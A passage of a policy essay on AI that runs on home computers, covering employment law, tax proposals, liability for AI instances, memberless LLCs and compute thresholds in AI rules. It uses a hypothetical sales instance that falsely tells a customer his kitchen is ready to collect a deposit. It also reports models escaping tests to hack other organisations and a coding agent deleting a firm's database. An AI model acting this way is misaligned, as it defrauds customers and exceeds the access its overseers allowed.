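Finally, employment law applies only when there is an employer. If the bookkeeper loses her job, sets up a one-person company and uses three AI instances to do the books for several workshops, she can legally work 80 hours a week for less than the minimum wage. Courts sometimes rule that a supposedly independent contractor is really an employee, but owning the equipment and serving several clients would both count against such a ruling in her case.

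### Laws that start at a certain headcount

Many employment laws spare small firms, and they measure a firm's size by counting its employees.

| Law | Smallest employer it covers |
|---|---|
| German law on works councils | 5 employees |
| US Civil Rights Act (discrimination at work) | 15 employees |
| US Family and Medical Leave Act | 50 employees |
| US WARN Act (60 days' notice of mass layoffs) | 100 employees |

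A one-person company never reaches these headcount thresholds, which hardly matters while it has nobody to protect. Workers who remain at a shrinking firm, however, lose protections when it falls below a threshold. If a firm with 60 employees replaces 15 of them with software, the other 45 eventually lose their federal right to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a new baby or a serious illness. Lawmakers could use revenue instead of headcount, but that would cover wholesalers and other firms with high sales and thin profits.

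Some American proposals from 2026 have a similar gap, because they deal with layoffs and retraining, and a company that never hired anyone has no one to lay off or retrain. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes three of them. One would make large employers report layoffs caused by AI, another would improve federal tracking of such layoffs, and a third would give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they retrain.

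### Strikes when the replacement is a copy

A strike works by costing the employer money. Suppose 20 bookkeepers at an accounting firm go on strike, the firm loses $10,000 a day in fees, and replacing them would take 60 working days. The firm stands to lose $600,000, so it has good reason to settle. If it could replace them with 20 AI instances in an afternoon, it would lose about $5,000.

American employers can already legally hire permanent replacements for workers who strike over pay. British law bans agencies from supplying temporary staff to do strikers' work, but the ban wouldn't cover a downloaded model, which isn't agency staff.

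Unions can bargain over AI before it is good enough to replace their members. The Writers Guild of America did this in 2023, when a 148-day strike won limits on how Hollywood studios use AI. But such contracts expire, and the union may have to win the same limits again when the software is much better. Joiners and other manual workers keep their bargaining power as long as robots can't do their work. A few may even gain some, since a firm with hundreds of AI instances and one delivery driver depends heavily on the driver.

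### A $100,000 employee and $10,000 of compute

Taxes linked to employment bring in roughly three-quarters of US federal revenue and over 42% of British tax receipts, according to djarid's personal website. The US figure is plausible, since income tax raises about half of federal revenue and payroll taxes about a third, and some income tax falls on investments rather than wages.

Revenue from taxing pay, as a share of national income, equals the average tax rate times labour's share of that income. A 30% tax raises 18% of national income when labour's share is 60%, but only 3% when it is 10%. Even a 100% tax would then raise no more than 10%.

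For a single firm, the loss depends on who gets the money the firm saves. Suppose an American company replaces an employee earning $100,000 with $10,000 of compute and sells as much as before. The employee is single and has no other income. The table uses 2026 federal rates and leaves out state taxes and a small unemployment tax.

| Federal tax | With the employee | With compute, if the company keeps the saving | With compute, if customers get the saving |
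|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll tax paid by the employer | $7,650 | $0 | $0 |
| Payroll tax paid by the employee | $7,650 | $0 | $0 |
| Income tax | $13,170 | $0 | $0 |
| Corporate tax on the saving | $0 | $20,510 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$28,470** | **$20,510** | **$0** |

The company saves $97,650 because it no longer pays the salary or its half of the payroll tax. If it keeps that money as profit, the government recovers most of its lost revenue by taxing it. The government could collect more than it lost if the company paid the after-tax profit to shareholders who owe 15% tax on dividends, which would raise another $11,570. But pension accounts and charities own many shares and pay no dividend tax. Social Security and Medicare lose their $15,300 in payroll tax in either case.

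If competitors make the same change, they will probably cut their prices until the whole saving goes to customers. The federal government then collects almost nothing apart from tax on the compute seller's profit. If the seller's profit margin is 20%, that tax would be $420. Cheap AI that anyone can copy makes this outcome more likely.

If the workshop's owner instead trades under her own name, the money she saves on bookkeeping becomes her profit, and she owes income tax and self-employment tax on it, much as the bookkeeper owed tax on her pay. American law already taxes a sole trader's profit as earnings from work, even if software did the work. The government collects this tax only while the owner still makes the profit.

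Faster growth could help government budgets in other ways. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the effect of AI raising annual productivity growth by half a percentage point, with everyone's income rising in proportion. After 30 years, US federal debt would be 39 percentage points of GDP below the official projection, in which it rises from 101% to 175% of GDP. But 30 of those 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy, which they doubt voters would accept. Their most disruptive scenario has only 6% fewer people in work, so it is much milder than an economy in which AI can do any desk job.

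### Taxing tokens, chips and electricity

The most direct remedy is to tax the AI. In August 2026, three Democrats in the U.S. House introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which went to two committees. Large AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue. The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the tax would fund public jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

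On the $10,000 of compute in the example, a 3% tax raises $300. Making up the whole $28,470 would take a 285% tax. Even if the company kept the saving and paid corporate tax on it, closing the remaining gap would take an 80% tax. The bill's rates could fund a jobs programme but couldn't replace taxes on pay.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, explain how a government might collect a token tax. The data centre's owner would count and report the tokens, so an AI company couldn't easily understate its sales. If the count looked unreliable, officials would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so Argentina could collect it on a model running in Texas.

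None of this works for AI run on a personal computer, because there is no data-centre owner to count the tokens and no sale to tax. Irwin and colleagues call this an unsolved problem and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That might work for a company with a room full of data-centre chips, but to cover gaming cards, the tax office would have to monitor millions of home computers and work out whether each was processing invoices or running a video game.

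The House bill instead taxes the company that runs an open-weight model to reduce its workforce costs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A firm that had just dismissed its bookkeeper might owe the tax if it were large enough. A one-person company that never had a bookkeeper could argue that it hadn't reduced its workforce costs.

A high token tax would also push people towards home machines. Renting Fable 5.2 to do an hour's worth of the workshop's bookkeeping costs $10, compared with about $3.65 for a weaker model on the home machine. A 2% tax would add 20 cents, which few owners would notice, but a 285% tax would raise the rental price to $38.50, and many would then accept the weaker model.

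Governments could tax the hardware instead, since almost everyone buys it from a shop. Payroll tax on the bookkeeper's annual wage of $16,640 raised about $2,550 a year. A tax on the home machine's $6,000 price would have to be 170% to raise as much over the machine's four-year life, and people who bought the same hardware only to play games would pay it too.

Taxing electricity would do even less. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* on a House bill that would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour and raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. The bill exempts small users, but even without the exemption the workshop would owe about 89 cents a year in tax on the electricity used for its bookkeeping.

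The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* describes a more general difficulty. A tax that slows AI down by greatly reducing its use leaves little to tax, so it probably can't also raise a lot of money. Supporters of a tax on AI often want it to do both.

### Taxing what people buy

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend moving from taxes on pay to taxes on consumption as labour's share falls. People eventually spend much of their income, whether it came from wages, shares or a graphics card. In their model, a constant consumption tax at rate t is equivalent to taxing pay, and taxing everyone's existing wealth once, at this rate:

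equivalent rate = t ÷ (1 + t)

A 25% tax on purchases therefore works like a 20% tax on pay plus a single 20% levy on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because money saved for later buys as much, relative to money spent now, as it would without the tax. (Retired people who already paid income tax on their savings may see the levy on wealth differently.)

Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when the final customer is a person, such as someone paying for a chatbot at home. They would exempt businesses, because taxing inputs makes production less efficient. A workshop that makes chairs would pay no token tax but would charge tax on each chair it sold. That tax would be the same whether a bookkeeper, a data centre or a home computer did the workshop's accounts, so the government wouldn't need to know which one did.

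Irwin and colleagues also want to exempt businesses from the token tax, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that firms have a tax incentive to replace employees with AI and that a token tax would help correct it. A firm that replaces an employee with AI is a business customer, so it would be exempt.

A consumption tax has gaps too. If a family replaces a paid tutor with AI on its own computer, there is no purchase to tax. Korinek and Lockwood list untaxed work at home among the limits on consumption taxes, and capable home AI would create much more of it. British businesses also needn't charge value-added tax, the main European consumption tax, until their annual sales pass £90,000. An economy with many more one-person companies would have many more sellers below that threshold.

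Poorer people spend a larger share of their income, so a consumption tax alone takes a larger share of it. Korinek and Lockwood would use the revenue to pay everyone the same amount. Suppose a 25% tax funds a payment of $10,000 to each person. Someone who buys $20,000 worth of goods before tax pays $5,000 in tax and ends up $5,000 ahead, while someone who buys $400,000 worth pays $100,000 and ends up $90,000 behind.

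The United States would have to create a national value-added tax almost from scratch. It is the only one of the 38 OECD countries without one, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025).

### Taxing profits, high pay and land

djarid objects that Korinek and Lockwood protect the owners of AI from tax. That overstates it. They would spare the normal return on capital, meaning the profit investors need before they will invest at all, because taxing it discourages investment. Anything above that is what economists call a rent, and they would tax rents heavily. A monopoly's extra profit is a rent, and so is the income from unimproved land. The trouble is that a very profitable AI company may have a monopoly or may simply have taken a big risk that paid off.

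Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, ask which taxes could leave every group of workers better off than before AI. Their model has workers whom AI can replace, workers who build AI but are also useful elsewhere, and workers such as nurses who do neither. While AI is still taking over the replaceable jobs, pay follows this rule:

builders' pay ÷ replaceable workers' pay = a constant × (AI productivity)^(1 ÷ builders' share of the cost of making AI)

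If builders account for half the cost of making AI, doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of builders' pay to other workers' pay. Training more people as builders doesn't reduce this ratio in the model, because it doesn't depend on how many workers are in each group.

The government can tax the builders and pay the people AI replaces. If it only wants to maintain the replaced workers' old standard of living, the tax rate it needs rises and later falls. Suppose there is one builder for each replaced worker. When the builder earns $100,000 and the worker has lost $20,000, the rate is 20%. When the builder earns $400,000 and the worker has lost $40,000, it is 10%. If the government wants builders and replaced workers to gain equally from AI, the rate has to keep rising.

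If a monopoly makes the AI, taxing its profits can eventually cover workers' losses, but not at first, when the profits are still smaller than the losses.

Jackson and Kanik's remedy depends on the gains being concentrated in a few places, such as engineers' salaries or a monopoly's profits. Open weights would spread the gains among everyone who buys cheaper services. A consumption tax could reach some of those gains, but a tax on AI companies mostly couldn't. Their economic model also assumes that people work just as much when taxes on pay rise, which makes such taxes look better than they are.

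Land is easier to tax because nobody can hide it or move it abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce the supply. The tax office also doesn't need to know whether the owner uses AI. But if land rent were a tenth of national income, even a 100% tax on it would raise only about half as much as the 30% tax on pay raised when labour's share was 60%.

Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and use some of what they produce for their own purposes. Consumption taxes then miss much of the economy, because the AI systems' spending isn't human consumption. The government has to tax their capital directly, weighing what it takes now against what it leaves to grow. In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at about 4%. If $1,000 of capital grows by 20% in a year to $1,200, the government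 takes $48 for people and leaves $1,152 to keep growing. If people care more about steady consumption over time, the best rate rises to about 11%. This analysis doesn't apply when a person owns the computer and spends the proceeds, as the workshop's owner does.

### Public ownership and universal income

A government that owned part of the AI industry could collect income from it without a new tax every year. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes this in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI would issue new shares to a public fund until it held half of each company. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's value each year on payments to the public and on services such as health care. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, considers the bill unlikely to pass.

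If the fund were worth $1 trillion, 5% of it would come to about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. The fund would need to be worth $6.8 trillion for 5% to match the $1,000 that Alaska's oil fund paid each resident in 2025.

Korinek and Lockwood favor public shareholdings because they work as insurance. The shares pay little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if it replaces most workers, which is when the government would most need money. But they offer poor insurance against AI that people run on their own computers. If open-weight models took over most bookkeeping, AI companies' shares might fall just as bookkeepers lost their jobs. Shares in chip makers would probably do better, since home users would still have to buy graphics cards.

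The government could also own chips and give everyone time on them. A tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 would cost about $250 billion at the price of Amazon's Indiana data centre. Divided equally among Americans, it would give each person the equivalent of a little under two hours a day on the workshop's graphics card, enough to do about six and a half hours' worth of bookkeeping. That bookkeeping would be worth a lot at today's pay, but very little once everyone had the same computing time.

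A universal income gives people money instead, whether AI runs in a data centre or at home, but it would be hard to fund. Paying every American $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, roughly four-fifths of what the federal government now collects, and the government would still need a tax that worked when much of the AI ran at home.

AI companies have also published proposals. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests investment accounts and wage insurance if US unemployment is around 5%, and more generous unemployment insurance at 10%. If unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, the company expects the country to need new taxes and perhaps a basic income. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI suggested higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income (Fortune, 2026) and a public wealth fund that would invest in AI firms and other businesses and pay the returns to citizens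 (The Next Web, 2026).

These companies would lose from some of the proposals they have made and gain from others. Anthropic accepts that token taxes would reduce its revenue, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from using models. But its 2025 list of ideas also included faster permits for the data centres it needs. Korinek sat on Anthropic's economic advisory council, and the list drew on his work with Lockwood. OpenAI's fund would be a large new buyer of AI companies' shares, and a general tax on corporate income would spread the cost over every profitable business. Above all, an AI company pays nothing today when it promises to support high taxes once unemployment is extreme.

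The unemployment rate may also be a poor trigger. Official US statistics count people as employed if they worked in their own business that week, even if it made no money. If a million former bookkeepers opened one-person companies and found no customers, unemployment might hardly rise, and the House bill would keep its lowest tax rates. Anthropic says governments should also watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of income.

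### Who insures the owner of a one-person company?

Many countries insure people through their jobs. American employers pay half of their employees' Social Security and Medicare contributions and also pay for unemployment insurance. Self-employed people pay both halves and usually get no unemployment benefit if their business fails. More generous unemployment insurance, Anthropic's main proposal if unemployment reaches 10%, would therefore miss many people who had followed the common advice to start a business with AI.

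Chinese cities including Suzhou and Shenzhen are encouraging people to start one-person AI companies by offering cheap workspace and help with the cost of compute. This support makes it cheaper to start a company, but it doesn't replace an employer's social insurance contributions. A Chinese employee typically pays 8% of their wage towards a pension, and the employer adds 16%. Self-employed people can join the same scheme, but they generally pay 20% of an earnings figure they choose, with no employer contribution, and unemployment insurance usually still requires an employer. An owner can get fuller cover by registering as the company's employee, but then has to pay both the employee's and the employer's shares.

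Even the cheaper option was a heavy cost for the founder in Hangzhou whose company was down to its last 986 yuan. A government that wants people to take such risks could insure them directly instead of through their jobs, and pay for it from general taxation. It would then need even more revenue from sources other than wages.

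## Who would answer in law for what a person's AI instances do?

An owner who replaces employees with AI instances owes the instances nothing, but still has duties to everyone they deal with. Suppose the furniture workshop branches out into fitted kitchens, and its owner runs 200 instances of an open-weight model on her home machine. Each handles one customer, and they take turns using the graphics card. She uses a version of the developer's model that a hobbyist retrained to be more persuasive and put online for free.

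The owner tells the instances to bring in deposits before the end of the month. One writes to a customer that his kitchen is finished and will arrive once he pays $20,000. He pays, but there is no kitchen. The owner never saw the message and has already spent the money on old debts.

### If a person had told the lie

If a human salesman had written that message, the customer could sue both him and the workshop. Employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if they chose and supervised the employees carefully. This rule, called vicarious liability, doesn't extend to contractors, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out.

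In a related body of law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An agent's contracts bind the principal if the agent had authority to make them or reasonably seemed to have it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law, as an analogy for AI. Under the Restatement, the principal is also liable for an agent's civil wrongs if they fall within the agent's actual authority or the principal approves them afterwards.

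These rules assume that a person did the act. An AI instance isn't a person in law, and the Restatement treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the instance is legally more like the workshop's van than its driver. If a van's faulty brakes injure people, its maker may have to compensate them even without proof that it was careless. Lawmakers have begun to apply this kind of liability, called product liability, to software.

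If the workshop is a company, its owner normally risks only the money she put into it. But limited liability doesn't protect owners from claims over wrongs they commit themselves, so she could be personally liable if the lie counts as her own.

### What the owner owes

The customer's easiest claim is for breach of contract. He paid for a kitchen and didn't get one, so the seller owes him $20,000 no matter who or what wrote the message. Most American states also have a law that lets software form a binding contract even if nobody reviewed it.

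Businesses have had little success disowning what their software told people. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, but lost to a passenger who had relied on the chatbot's promise of a discount. In *AI and Liability*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) argues from cases like this that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. On 9 June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. According to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026), Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google had built the AI and published its output, so the ruling doesn't settle how to divide responsibility among a developer, a hobbyist and a workshop.

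An American appeals court came closer to answering that question on 4 August 2026. Amazon had sued the AI company Perplexity under the federal anti-hacking law because its assistant shops on Amazon's website for users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the software's design decided the outcome. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's own browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

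The court ruled only on access under the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, as McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. But its reasoning applies more strongly to home AI, because the workshop's owner has the model, the instructions and the internet connection all on her own machine.

Treating the instance as a tool leaves a gap in the law of fraud, which generally requires somebody to have known that a statement was false or not to have cared whether it was true. If a salesman knowingly lies, his employer has to pay. If an instance lies without its owner's knowledge, nobody meets that requirement, because the law doesn't recognise an instance as knowing anything. Stockopedia reports that one of the judges in the Amazon case asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The customer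 can probably get his deposit back, but he may not get the punitive damages that American courts sometimes award for fraud, so an owner may be legally better off with a lying instance than with a lying employee.

### When reasonable care isn't enough

The customer could also argue that the owner was careless. Suppose each instance has a 1-in-10,000 chance of cheating someone out of $20,000 on any working day. If 200 instances work 250 days a year, they would cheat about five people out of a total of $100,000 a year, or $400 per working day. Reviewing each instance for 15 minutes a day would take 50 hours and cost $2,000 a day at $40 an hour.

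American courts often judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent. Full review costs five times as much as the harm here, so the owner might not be negligent if she skipped it. A court could still expect her to take a cheaper precaution, such as approving every request for money. But if she takes the cheaper precautions and they don't catch everything, the remaining victims have no claim in negligence. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem of harm that reasonable care can't prevent.

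The alternative is strict liability, under which the owner pays for the harm even if she was careful. She would then run 200 instances only if they earned her at least $100,000 a year more than their other costs. Employers already bear this kind of risk for their employees, and it seems odd to excuse an owner because she replaced her employees with software.

Victims who never dealt with the owner are in a weaker position because they have no contract to rely on. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computers without anyone telling them to. Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, found no clear answer. US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. His position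 indicates how a regulator will approach such cases, but it doesn't bind the courts.

### One excuse fewer in California

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm. That covers the developer, the hobbyist and the workshop's owner. None of them may argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

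The law doesn't give the customer a new claim, so he still has to prove that a defendant broke a contract or was careless. Defendants can also still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more to blame. Foreseeability may let part of the old excuse back in. The hobbyist can't claim that the model acted on its own, but he can claim that nobody could have predicted it would invent a kitchen. (A court might answer that inventing things is a fairly predictable result of training a model to be as persuasive as possible.)

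Blaming the developer is harder. If the original model would have refused to lie, the developer can point to the retraining and the owner's instructions. The customer still has good reason to try, because in California each party whose negligence contributed to a financial loss can be liable for all of it. If he could show that a rich developer was 5% to blame, he might recover the whole $20,000 from it. But courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses between people who never dealt with each other, so his claim would probably fail.

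### Software as a product in Europe

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), wouldn't help a European customer recover his $20,000, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products without the customer having to prove carelessness, and it counts software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's computer or in the cloud. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property that isn't purely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work.

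If the instance had also deleted his family photographs while fetching the kitchen plans from his computer, the directive would cover that loss, provided he had no backup. The directive also makes the case easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the defendant doesn't comply or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It can also find a product defective because another product from the same production series was defective. If courts apply this rule to AI models, a defect proven in one copy could be grounds for finding every identical copy defective.

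He would still need a manufacturer to sue. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects the hobbyist. The developer's position is less clear, because a company may give a model away to attract customers for its other services, and giving a product away in the course of business still counts as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, an article for small Austrian businesses, suspects that a company's free download wouldn't qualify for the exemption. Even without the exemption, the developer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably came from the retraining.

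A business that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. If a firm had sold the retrained model, the customer could sue that firm. The workshop's owner might also count as a manufacturer if she had done the retraining herself. Januschewsky thinks a business doesn't become a manufacturer just by using AI internally.

| Who | The $20,000 deposit | The photographs, under the EU directive |
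|---|---|---|
| The workshop's owner | Owed under the contract | Probably not liable, unless she retrained the model |
| The hobbyist | Probably owes nothing | Probably exempt |
| A firm that sold the retrained model | Owes it only if careless, and perhaps not even then | Liable if the model was defective |
| The original developer | Probably owes nothing | Depends on why it released the model and where the defect arose |

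If the modifier is an amateur and the business only uses the result, perhaps nobody is liable without fault. The customer would then have to rely on ordinary national law and show that the owner was careless with his computer.

The directive doesn't help business customers in such cases. Brinsa describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, after finding a password-like key in an unrelated file. The rental firms couldn't have claimed for lost records under the directive's new rules, because they use those records for work.

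The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, but each country has to put it into national law. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) found in September that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, notes that it includes the open-source exemption. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December. Until a country puts the directive into national law, people there generally can't rely on it in a lawsuit against a private company.

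### Could the customer collect?

A court judgment is worth only what the defendant can pay. If the owner trades under her own name, the customer can pursue her savings and some of her other property. If the workshop is a company, the contract is with the company. Suppose it has $5,000 in cash and equipment and owes other people $30,000. With the customer's claim its debts come to $50,000, so each creditor gets ten cents in the dollar and he gets $2,000. (He would be wise to have paid by credit card, since the card company might refund him.)

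An owner could go further and set up a separate company for each instance. In the 1960s, a New York taxi owner divided his fleet among ten companies with two cabs each, and each cab carried only the minimum $10,000 of insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court rejected the complaint as it stood, and said that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

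At $100 each, 200 companies would cost $20,000 to register, and the instances could do the paperwork. Courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts, especially if the owners mixed its money with their own or set it up to cheat people. But the customer would first have to find out who the owner was, and then prove that the owner had done this. Since March 2025, the US Treasury has exempted American companies from a rule that required them to report their owners.

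### A company with nobody in it

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that an American company could have no human owner. He relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible type of company whose owners are called members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), he sets out the steps. Someone founds an LLC and writes into its operating agreement, the company's internal rules, that it will act on a program's output. The founder then leaves, and no member remains to change the agreement.

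In more than twenty states, an LLC dissolves by default after 90 consecutive days without members. But the operating agreement can change or remove that rule, and New York's statute also lets the agreement set the period. If Bayern is right, the program could then use the memberless company to own property, sign contracts and sue people.

Lawyers who hear this tend to object that a court would call the result absurd or decide that legislators never intended it. Bayern replies that it isn't clear who would sue. If a software-run LLC bought and paid for a house, he sees no reason why the seller should get the house back and keep the money. He also thinks judges would struggle to distinguish such an LLC from one whose only member has promised never to interfere, because the two work in much the same way. A company founded in a permissive state can generally do business in other states too.

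Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted much of this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He expected such companies to do best in crime, where having no human to punish is an advantage. He also doubted that governments could stop them, because states compete for company registrations and companies can easily move. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues looked for similar possibilities in German and Swiss law. British law is stricter in requiring every company to have at least one human director.

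Bayern's reading of the statutes is plausible, but it seems no court has confirmed it. There are practical obstacles too. American banks generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, and the agent that Listen Labs told to start a business couldn't open an advertising account without a human's selfie and identity document. For the defrauded customer, a memberless LLC would be much like any other company with little money, except that it would have no owner for him to pursue. He might still sue the founder for carelessly setting it running.

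### Identifying agents

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, discusses registration and identifiers for AI agents. Companies have to register before they do business, and a similar rule for agents could link each one to someone who can be taken to court. The workshop's owner might register once and receive a digital key, which her 200 instances would use to sign their messages. The customer could then look up who was behind the offer before he paid.

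People who plan to cheat won't register, and nobody can see which programs are running on a home computer. A register of individual instances would also be out of date within minutes, because an owner can start and delete them at will. Registering owners is more practical, and it might work without home inspections if banks and payment companies refused to deal with unregistered agents. But criminals could still steal keys or pay someone to register for them, and finding the owner doesn't help if she has no money.

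### Making owners buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would address that, as it does for drivers. With five frauds a year at $20,000 each, the owner's premium would be at least $100,000, or $500 per instance. Insurers would probably charge less to owners who approved every payment request, and would in effect set safety standards without a regulator having to write them.

Copying makes these risks unusually hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 workshops, and each has a 1% chance of a $20,000 claim in a year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims and very rarely more than 130, so $2.6 million is nearly always enough. But if all the workshops run the same model, and there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes every copy cheat, the insurer could face 10,000 claims at once, which would cost $200 million. The average cost is the same in both cases,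 but in the second the insurer needs far larger reserves or a government guarantee. It could instead cap its total payments, but then victims would not be fully compensated in the years with the most claims.

### AI that obeys the law

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when their owners order it. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises their idea that an agent would be a "legal actor" with duties of its own, but not a legal person with rights. This could close the gap in the law of fraud. If the law could treat the instance as having knowingly lied, courts could hold its owner responsible, as they would an employer for an employee's lie.

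This is hard to rely on for home AI because the owner has the weights. Anyone who can retrain a model to be more persuasive can probably also retrain it to be less law-abiding, and then share the result. Building in obedience to the law would still help prevent accidents, which may be more common than deliberate misuse. The workshop's owner, for example, never wanted to cheat anyone. But owners who want an AI that will help them break the law are the most likely to remove this safeguard.

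### Letting an AI own property and be sued

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), proposing that AI systems with their own goals should have the right to make contracts, hold property and bring certain lawsuits. Their main aim is to prevent conflict between people and AI, since an AI that can earn and keep money would have something to lose by attacking the people it trades with. Its victims could also claim compensation from that money. Idaho and Utah, however, have already passed laws against legal personhood for AI.

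Salib and Goldstein have in mind powerful systems with lasting aims, not sales instances like the workshop's, 200 of which run on one graphics card. Giving these instances legal personhood could let the workshop's owner avoid paying damages. If each instance owned $10 and it alone were liable for its lies, she could keep the profits while a deceived customer could recover at most $10. A law could prevent this by keeping her liable as well, but then the customer would gain little from being able to sue the instance. Punishing the instance would achieve even less, because the owner could delete it and start an identical one the same day.

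## Can rules written for AI companies and data centres reach AI that runs at home?

The kitchen customer can sue only after he has lost his money. Laws written specifically for AI are mostly meant to prevent harm, by requiring companies that develop powerful models to look for dangers before anyone uses them. Governments also restrict exports of advanced chips and can order a company to switch off a model in its data centre. Few of these measures affect the workshop's owner, because she runs a downloaded model on a graphics card from a shop and no AI company handles her requests.

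### Which models the rules cover

Lawmakers wanted a way to identify powerful models before anyone could test them. The European Union and California both chose the amount of compute used in training, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

| Rule | Models it covers | Status in December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Over 10^25 FLOP of training | Enforceable since August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
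| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP of training | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | Voluntary | None |

European law presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk". The developer must assess and reduce that risk, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. SB 53 requires developers to publish information about each new model above its own threshold and to report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

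The European duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for a year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing and order corrections (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks after these powers took effect, the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

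The American order asks developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The order covers models based on what they can do rather than how much compute went into them. The government hasn't published the details, and outsiders can't tell, among other things, which models are covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

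The workshop's AI bookkeeper falls below both compute thresholds. By the rule of thumb, training a model with 27 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 27 billion × 15 trillion operations, or about 2.4 × 10^24. That is about a quarter of the European threshold and a fortieth of the Californian one. The Commission can designate a model below the European threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough, but the duties would then fall on Alibaba, which developed the bookkeeper's model, not on the workshop.

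The rules place even less of a burden on the hobbyist who retrained the model to be more persuasive. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. The original training used 2.4 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that would take one gaming card more than 250 years.

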